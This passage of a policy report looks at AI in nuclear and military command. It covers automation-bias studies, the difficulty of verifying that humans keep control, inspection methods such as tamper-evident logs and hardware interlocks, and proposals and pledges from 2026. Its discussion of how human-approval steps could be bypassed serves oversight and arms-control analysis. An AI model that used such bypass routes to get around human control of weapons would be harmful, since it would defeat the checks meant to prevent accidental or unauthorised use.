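The members of Parliament were the group closest to real decisions, and their answers fit the theory badly. In theory, automating a threat works by making it more credible. The members found the automated threat no more credible, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations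 are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either. Each member also read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

The researchers also removed one of the main practical difficulties by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A government making this threat in reality would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed, was running and would not be stopped. Schwartz and Horowitz expect uncertainty about this to matter, and leave it to later research.

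The threat could backfire on the state that makes it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compared automated threats with vague ones that didn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Members of the public who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, were more supportive of military spending and were less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. But the first public survey found no significant difference on these points between automated and ordinary nuclear threats, so most of the backlash may come from threatening nuclear war at all.

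This suggests that governments may have a motive to formally weaken their reservations on nuclear use. An automatic system can't frighten an enemy that doesn't know about it, so a government that wanted this advantage would have to announce that a machine was in charge. That would openly contradict a promise such as the one the United States and China made in Lima. Schwartz and Horowitz noted in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge, but later that year Russia told the NPT conference that human judgment plays a "decisive role". The experiments don't show that any government is planning to automate its threats, and the result on credibility among members of Parliament suggests the gain would be limited.

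### From the laboratory to the command post

The aircraft studies probably underestimate how often a targeting cell would accept a wrong recommendation. Half of the advice in those studies was wrong, and a system that performed so badly would never enter service. People who work with a reliable system have less reason to look for mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

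Participants could also see the aircraft on the screen, and in the easier rounds its visible features were enough to identify it. The experiments didn't measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm, or when it never shows a better option, a problem that War on the Rocks distinguishes from ordinary automation bias.

A targeting cell also works under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and the fault would then lie with senior commanders rather than biased operators. This may help reconcile the Israeli experiment with reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, since an officer can distrust a system and still approve its targets because superiors demand them. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures with whole teams.

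Distrust may also do little to limit how many targets officers approve when a system proposes a large number. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers rejected half of the system's targets, they would still approve more than 9,000 a year.

A president's situation differs even more from the experiments. Participants in the aircraft studies practised with feedback and then made ten quick decisions on their own. A president would face a real launch decision perhaps once, with senior officers on the phone and no way to learn from a mistake. We therefore can't use the rates at which cadets followed wrong advice to estimate how likely a president is to accept a false warning. The finding about well-tested advisers may be more relevant, because a president would also have to take claims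 about the warning system's reliability on trust.

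## Can anyone check that a reservation is being kept?

No government can currently check whether another keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons, except by spying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify this. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the interviewer, Greitens, asked former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz how meaningful the nuclear pledges are when any use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify".

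With enough access, an inspector could probably establish that a launch system requires a person to act at some step. It is much harder to establish whether that person could refuse in a crisis, and even the government that owns the system may not know.

### Why it is harder than counting missiles

Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other how many missiles and bombers they had, and each could send inspectors up to 18 times a year to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a country needs years to build a large new force, so occasional visits were enough to catch a serious violation.

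Inspectors have nothing similar to count when they check for human approval. A Patriot battery looks the same from outside whether it needs an operator's approval to fire or fires automatically. Arms negotiators faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, because a bomber that carries cruise missiles can look just like one that doesn't. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979 but never in force, dealt with this by requiring visible differences related to what the aircraft could do. But software can take over an operator's job without any visible change to the launch console.

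Software can also change between visits. Inspectors might spend a week establishing that a program cannot approve its own recommendations, and engineers could install another version the next day. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that people often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could still shape how they use it for years. This is a good answer to the worry that rules about kinds of systems would be out of date immediately, but it doesn't help with a setting that an officer can change in seconds.

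Secrecy is a harder obstacle to overcome. Anyone who knows how a launch order travels also knows which people to kill or which cables to cut to stop it. Even a government that is keeping its promise therefore has a good reason to turn inspectors away, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on limits on training the largest models. Such training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can measure. But a program that ranks targets or filters radar tracks might run on a single server. Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because its standards and testing practices are already partly public. For example, two governments could agree to test their warning software by the same published method without describing the software.

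### Three facts to establish

To show that a human really controls an action, an inspector would have to establish three things:

- **A human step exists.** The system cannot act, in its normal mode, until a person does something.
- **Nobody can bypass it.** No automatic mode, shared code or secret order lets the action happen without that person.
- **The person can refuse.** They have enough time and information to recognise a bad recommendation, and enough freedom to reject it.

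If Soviet inspectors had visited an American Minuteman launch centre in 1976, they would have found two officers and a panel with code switches, showing that a human step existed. To learn that the switches were normally set to all zeros, they would have had to check the settings or read the crew's manual. A visit in the 1960s would not have revealed the secret pre-delegation to senior commanders, because the instructions were not in the launch centre.

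The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only one check on the target, and it could not work. An inspector who confirmed only that a human step existed and could not be bypassed might still have approved the crew's arrangements.

### What each method could show

| Method | Does a human step exist? | Can anyone bypass it? | Could the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Only on the government's word | Only on its word | Only if it gives details |
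| Exchange of doctrine | Shows who is supposed to approve | No | A little, if it covers staffing and deadlines |
| Observed exercise | Yes, during the exercise | No | Partly, in calm conditions |
| Inspection of interfaces | Yes | Only routes visible at the console | Partly, by showing what the person sees |
| Tamper-evident log | Yes, for recorded actions | Partly, if an independent record matches | Partly, from times and refusals |
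| Hardware interlock | Yes | Strong evidence against it | No |
| Intelligence gathering | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Declarations are the easiest measure to adopt, and they are more useful when they are specific. "Humans will remain in control" is almost impossible to disprove. A government could instead declare that two analysts examine every missile warning, that both see the separate satellite and radar readings, and that neither needs a superior's permission to report a false alarm. A single defector or leaked manual could disprove this.

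When states exchange doctrine, they also learn the reasoning behind each other's rules, such as the rule for who takes over if the president is dead. This can reveal misunderstandings, but officers don't always follow doctrine.

An observed exercise is the most direct way to test whether people can refuse. Visitors could supply, say, 30 errors for the host to plant in the queue. A team that catches half of all errors should find about 15, while one that catches a tenth should find about three, so even a small test would show the difference. But the host chooses the team, the team knows that visitors are watching, and nobody believes that missiles are coming, so a good score would prove little about how the team would perform in a crisis. A bad score would be more informative, because officers who miss errors under such easy conditions are unlikely to do better under attack.

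Inspectors could examine the screens and controls the person uses to see whether refusing takes more effort than approving, whether a countdown is running, and whether the person can open the original sensor readings. The host state could protect its secrets by loading invented data, but the inspectors would have to trust that the console they are shown is the one used in the real command post.

A tamper-evident log could cover what happens when no inspector is present. It would work like this:

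1. The computer records each recommendation, the person's response and the time.
2. It calculates a short code from that entry and the code of the entry before it, so a later change to any entry would alter every code that follows.
3. Each day the government sends the newest code to the other side, which learns nothing about the contents.
4. If a dispute arises, the government opens the log, and the other side recalculates the codes to confirm that nobody has edited it.

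The codes can't show that an entry was true when it was made. An officer might leave an identity card in the reader and let a program approve attacks. The log would also omit any attack that nobody entered, so investigators would need to compare it with an independent record, such as the number of munitions used.

For air strikes, such logs could still be useful. If 1 percent of the recorded strikes had no genuine approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Investigators would still have to recognise that it lacked approval, perhaps by comparing the log with duty rosters. The recorded times would also show whether officers typically spent 12 minutes or 20 seconds on a target. An army is unlikely to show these records to an enemy, but it could show them to its own country's investigators. For nuclear launches, investigators would have almost nothing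 to sample, since the log would contain only drills and false alarms.

A hardware interlock is a physical part, such as a key switch, that keeps a circuit open until a person closes it. If the switch has no motor or electronic bypass, no software update can close it. Daryl Kimball proposed something similar in a July 2026 speech published by the Arms Control Association, saying that AI for early warning and launch systems should stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Inspectors could confirm this by tracing the wiring, but the wiring is what a government would least want to show them. Even if the disconnection were perfect, an officer could still read the program's assessment to the president.

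Intelligence gathering is the only method on the list that doesn't need the other government's consent. Satellites reveal little about a software setting, but intercepted messages, stolen manuals and defectors could reveal a bypass, or that officers get into trouble for refusing. Discovery can take a long time. Perimeter had been on duty for eight years before Blair described it publicly. An intelligence service that finds a violation may also keep it secret to protect its source.

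### Checks at home

A government's own inspectors can hold security clearances, arrive unannounced and read the manuals. They are much better placed than foreigners to find out what happens in a command post, but they depend on the government they are checking. The best-documented inspection bodies are American.

Congress can hold closed hearings, demand documents and refuse to pay for a system. It can also require the Pentagon to report certain events, such as waivers of the review for autonomous weapons. But a waiver notice doesn't show how operators use the weapon afterwards, and legislators can only ask about programmes they have heard of.

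Weapons reviews take place before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon conducts its own reviews. Reviewers who see the design can confirm that it includes a human step and insist that engineers remove ways to bypass it. But they can't confirm that the step will keep working once the weapon is in use. If the number of recommendations rises tenfold two years later, officers may no longer have time to read them, even if the software is exactly what the reviewers approved.

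The Pentagon's operational test office is better placed to study people and software together, because it examines how equipment performs with its users in realistic conditions. The Senate's draft defence act would give the office new testing duties, but Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both, the office would have to do more testing with a third of its budget.

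Tests in which full crews work at a wartime pace for days would be an obvious thing to drop, because running software against recorded data is cheaper. Those runs can show how often the software's recommendations are right, but not whether a tired officer notices the wrong ones. Dropping the crew tests could therefore remove the evidence that matters most for judging human control.

Inspectors general, who audit American government departments from within, can return after a system enters service and interview the people who use it. But their independence is limited. The defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, although Congress must then be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

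Incident records, such as the repository that the Senate draft would create, could fill some of the gaps. Each near miss where an officer rejected a bad recommendation would be evidence that refusal was possible in that unit at that time. An empty file would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, or that people were afraid to report one.

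### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, called for domestic checks of this kind in every nuclear-armed country. The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

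Williams argues that AI weakens three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. A review of only the launch system would also miss the AI already used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. Williams thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have to use AI to keep up.

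A fail-safe review would avoid the secrecy problem, because each country would examine its own systems. It could cover the human step, the ways around it and the conditions for refusing. But unless the reviewers published a summary, other governments could learn only that the review had taken place.

Kimball has proposed more outside scrutiny. In the July speech, Kimball asked nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the measures they have taken against the risks. In a September article in Arms Control Today, Kimball went further and called for independent audits. It is hard to see who would carry them out. A nuclear power is unlikely to show its command system to a rival's experts, and the rival has little reason to believe auditors the host appointed. Auditors from a state without nuclear weapons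 might be a compromise, if both sides trusted them with the secrets.

Kimball also wants states to build automated "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human had approved it. The firebreaks would also be automated, so somebody would have to check that they were on and could not be bypassed. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more broadly that cooperative security agreements must turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

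The most specific proposals for two rivals came from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Participants test ideas that governments are not ready to negotiate. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published their recommendations in *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026).

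*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes how their proposals differ. Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protection for civilian infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

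Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This may be the most useful proposal for verification, since inspectors need to know what to look for. A definition could require that the person sees data from two independent sensors and can reject the software's conclusion without asking anyone. The red line on nuclear use covers less, because an AI that persuaded a leader to launch would not have decided independently and so would not have crossed it.

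Another proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents that verification had failed to prevent. If one country's defensive software attacked the other's network by mistake, an official could call to say so before the other side retaliated. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, has questioned the value of the hotline the two militaries already have, because Chinese officials did not take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says no one on the Chinese side wants to talk until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. Baptista and Chen reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed the recommendations.

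### Have the nuclear powers discussed it?

Officials from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 to discuss their nuclear doctrines, according to anonymous diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). None of the five governments has publicly described what the officials said. France, which chairs the group, had announced an agenda in April that included reducing strategic risks, a nuclear test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. The agenda did not mention AI by name, though AI could come under strategic risks.

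It is therefore possible that the five have talked about human control in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

The United States and China have gone somewhat further. When Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the American account. The Chinese account included the line "AI must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, had already examined such measures for military AI.

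Some analysts would use such talks to work out the details that the pledges omit. CNAS (2026) recommends moving the discussion of nuclear AI to the working level, where experts could define concretely what implementation means. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides regularly compare how they identify and reduce specific risks, without negotiating a text. For example, an American expert might describe a test for false missile tracks and ask how Chinese engineers test for them. The answers would be hard to verify, but if a delegation could not describe any test, that would be some evidence that its country had none.

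### Is a pledge worth having if nobody can check it?

Supporters of the existing pledges argue that they set expectations before anyone builds the dangerous systems. War on the Rocks urges nuclear powers to agree on clear norms now to discourage destabilising uses of AI later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the statements on human control a step in the right direction, but says much more is needed.

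A pledge can influence decisions inside a government even if no foreigner can verify it. Suppose an officer is ordered to remove the last human analyst from a warning centre. If the president has promised to keep humans in control of "informing" nuclear decisions, the officer can ask how the order fits that promise. Somebody then has to give a reason, drop the plan or openly ignore the promise. Without the promise, the officer could offer only a personal opinion.

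The public promise of sole presidential control over nuclear weapons gave McGeorge Bundy grounds to object to President Johnson's inaccurate speech in 1964, but he couldn't make the president correct it.

Leaders also have their own reasons to keep some promises. Few presidents would want to let a machine start a nuclear war without them, so a pledge about the launch order mostly commits them to keeping a power they already value. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself. The temptation to automate is stronger in warning and planning, so promises about those would benefit most from verification, but they are also the hardest to verify.

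Critics worry that people will mistake the pledges for a solution. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that existing initiatives do not provide adequate safeguards, and that even AI that only supports decisions creates new routes to nuclear escalation. A legislature that believes the problem is solved may not ask how many minutes its warning officers have to assess an alert. A rival may take more risks in a crisis because it expects someone on the other side to catch a false alarm.

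American officials have made a similar complaint about the treaty that bans nuclear tests. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", the Arms Control Association reports. The US objected that the treaty's monitoring could not confirm compliance with a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. By the same standard, a promise of human control should reassure American officials even less, because it has no monitoring at all, while the test ban has a worldwide network of sensors.

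The objection is strongest when people read more into a pledge than it contains. For example, China did not promise in the 2024 Lima statement that its officers would double-check a computer's warning, but an American president might count on them to do so because of the statement.
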